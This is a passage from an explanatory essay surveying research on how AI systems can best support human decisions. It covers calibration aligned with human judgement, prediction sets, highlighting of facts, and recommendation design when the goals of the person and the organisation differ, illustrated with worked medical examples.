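Another approach is to adjust the model's probability so that the person can use it more easily. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a sensible person responds consistently. For example, a doctor who treats one patient should also treat any other for whom the doctor's own concern and the model's probability are both at least as high. They prove that even with a perfectly calibrated model, every consistent rule may be worse than the best possible rule.

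Suppose 1,000 patients fall into these four groups, and treatment is right when the probability of illness is at least 20%:

| | Model gives 5% | Model gives 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor unconcerned | 20 of 500 ill (4%) | 70 of 200 ill (35%) |
| Doctor concerned | 10 of 100 ill (10%) | 30 of 200 ill (15%) |

The model is calibrated, and patients who concern the doctor are ill slightly more often overall (13.3% against 12.9%). But among patients the model puts at 25%, those who concern the doctor are ill less often than those who don't. This could happen if a striking but harmless feature raises both the doctor's concern and the model's estimate. The negative weights on a manager's forecast arise in a similar way. The best rule treats only the unconcerned doctor's patients in the 25% column, for a total loss of 370. A consistent doctor can't follow that rule, and their best option is to treat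 everyone in the column, for a loss of 420.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the model's confidence aligned if the true probability never falls when both the person's confidence and the model's rise or stay the same. The alignment error is the largest such fall, which is 20 percentage points here (from 35% to 15%). If the error is zero, some consistent rule is optimal. For other cases, they prove an upper limit on the extra loss from using a consistent rule. That limit can be far too high to be useful. In the example it is 1,100, while the actual extra loss is 50.

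The remedy is multicalibration, which means calibrating the model separately within groups of cases, here defined by the person's own confidence. The doctor would first record their level of concern. The system would then show 35% to an unconcerned doctor and 15% to a concerned one, and either doctor could compare the figure with 20%. The figure already combines the doctor's judgement with the model's prediction, as Bayes' rule requires, so the doctor shouldn't adjust it again for the same concern.

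In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested alignment with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a calibrated probability from an AI system and could change their guess. In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that they tended to mislead players about whether the AI's probability was too high or too low, which gave an alignment error of 0.20. Two other groups had errors of 0.06 and 0.10. When players' first guess was wrong, these better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the first group.

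The researchers improved alignment by changing the cards that people saw, so that result doesn't measure what a designer could achieve. In a fourth group, players saw the same misleading cards but a recalibrated AI probability. Recalibration reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended on the best guess about 2 points more often than the original group. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration, using more data, to help more.

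### Narrowing the options

People often follow a model in the wrong cases. A prediction set reduces the need to judge when to trust the model. The system gives the person a short list of answers instead of one, and the person must choose from that list. A common method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to make the lists just long enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

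Suppose a doctor choosing among ten possible diagnoses is right 70% of the time, while the model's first choice is right 78% of the time. If the model instead offers a list of three that contains the right diagnosis in 95% of cases, and the doctor picks it in 85% of those cases, the doctor is right about 81% of the time, which is better than either alone. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis but gives the doctor more wrong ones to choose from. The list can range from one diagnosis, which leaves the decision to the model, to all ten, which gives the doctor no help.

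*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In an online game, 1,600 people fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI agent scored every option, and players could choose only options that scored within a set distance of the best one. The researchers varied this distance to find how much freedom gave the best results.

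Scores depended on how many squares caught fire. At the best setting, players scored about 30% better than players without help and 2.3% better than the AI agent, so people improved on a model that was far better than unaided players. But the gain over the agent is small, and the researchers chose the best setting from many using the same games, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They also acknowledge that one simple game is limited evidence about real decisions.

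If the designer finds the right setting, the method does no worse on average than full automation or full freedom, because both are among the choices. But it can still fail badly in a single case. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has been exposed to a rare poison can't diagnose poisoning if it isn't on the list. A hospital that uses such lists therefore needs a way for doctors to go outside them, but making that easy would bring back unnecessary overrides.

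### Choosing which facts to show

Instead of giving a prediction, a system can also help by showing the person the facts most worth inspecting. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* studies an algorithm that processes a full record, such as a job application or a medical file, and selects a few facts for a person with limited time. The facts are correct even if the algorithm selects them badly, and the person can combine them with information the algorithm doesn't have.

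The best selection of facts to show depends on how the person interprets the facts left out. A naive reader takes the facts shown at face value and assumes the rest are typical for a case with those facts. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose these facts. For example, if the algorithm always highlights the most alarming test results, a sophisticated reader infers that the remaining results are less alarming.

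A designer could exploit this by turning the selection into a code, highlighting a patient's age whenever treatment is right and the patient's weight whenever it isn't. A reader who knows the code learns whether to treat, but one who doesn't learns only an age or a weight. The paper proves that a policy optimal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable in general, while finding the best one for naive readers is feasible if the number of highlighted facts is fixed. The paper therefore recommends designing for naive readers.

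Showing more facts isn't always better for a naive reader. Suppose a patient has very high blood pressure but is also unusually fit, and the two cancel out. If there is room to show only one of these facts, either would mislead the reader, so the algorithm should show neither.

The paper's test is a simulation, with no human participants, based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. An algorithm that chose up to ten facts separately for each home had less than half the loss of one that showed the same facts for every home. It also did better than one that showed all 43 facts other than the price. However, the algorithm in this theory observes everything the loss depends on, so it can choose facts that lead the reader towards the right answer. A hospital's algorithm doesn't observe whether the patient is ill, so it couldn't choose so well. The closest evidence from people is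 the earlier house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which highlighting seemed to help people with one model but not with the other.

### When goals differ

The designs so far assume that the designer and the person want the same result. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), study people who also want to avoid departing from a recommendation. A judge may fear blame for doing so, for example, and a doctor may fear an audit.

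In the treatment example, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 20%. Suppose that departing from a recommendation adds 0.5 to the doctor's loss, half the loss from needless treatment. If the system recommends treatment, the doctor will refuse only when the probability is below 10%. If it recommends no treatment, the doctor will treat only when the probability is above 30%. Between 10% and 30%, the doctor does whatever the system recommends, even when private evidence points clearly the other way. Albright's finding that lenient recommendations changed judges' decisions mainly in borderline cases is consistent with this.

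McLaughlin and Spiess show that people in this position follow recommendations too much, and that a system can improve decisions by strategically withholding some of them. The hospital might give no recommendation for patients near the threshold, where the doctor's own evidence is most likely to change the right action. Replacing recommendations with probabilities might not be enough, because if everyone knows the threshold is 20%, a figure of 25% has the same effect as a recommendation to treat.

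A designer may instead want people to agree with the model as often as possible. In the fact-checking data, Agarwal and colleagues find that the best display for this has only two messages, one for all probabilities up to 52% and another for all higher ones. This display hides the uncertainty that would help people see when their own evidence should outweigh the model's prediction, so maximizing agreement is a poor goal if people know anything useful.

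The person may also weigh the outcomes differently from the organisation. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), Ruqing Xu analyses an organisation that designs a prediction algorithm and then either acts on its output or delegates to someone with private information and different priorities. Delegation is optimal exactly when the organisation would have made the same decision as that person if it had seen their information.

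Suppose a doctor counts a missed illness as 9 instead of 4 and therefore treats anyone whose probability of illness is above 10%. The model gives 100 patients a 15% probability, and the doctor's examination then separates them into two groups:

| Probability after the examination | Doctor treats | Hospital's loss if the doctor decides | Hospital's loss if it treats nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% or 8% | Only those at 32% | 42.5 | 60 |
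| 32% or 12% | Everyone | 85 | 60 |

In the first row, the hospital would have made the same choices as the doctor, so their different priorities do no harm. In the second, the doctor treats everyone, so the examination has no effect on the decisions. The hospital does better there by acting on the model alone, even though the doctor knows more.

Xu also shows that the most informative algorithm may not be the best one. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 15% probability and another 100 a 3% probability, and the doctor has no other evidence about them. If the doctor sees the exact figures, they treat the first group, and the hospital's loss is 97. If the system reveals only the 9% average, the doctor treats nobody, and the loss falls to 72. According to Xu, requiring the highest possible accuracy or insisting on a human decision-maker can therefore make decisions worse when priorities differ.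 But if the harms are weighed as the doctor weighs them, hiding the figures raises the loss from 112 to 162. Before restricting what doctors see, a hospital would need good reason to think that its own weighing of the harms is right.
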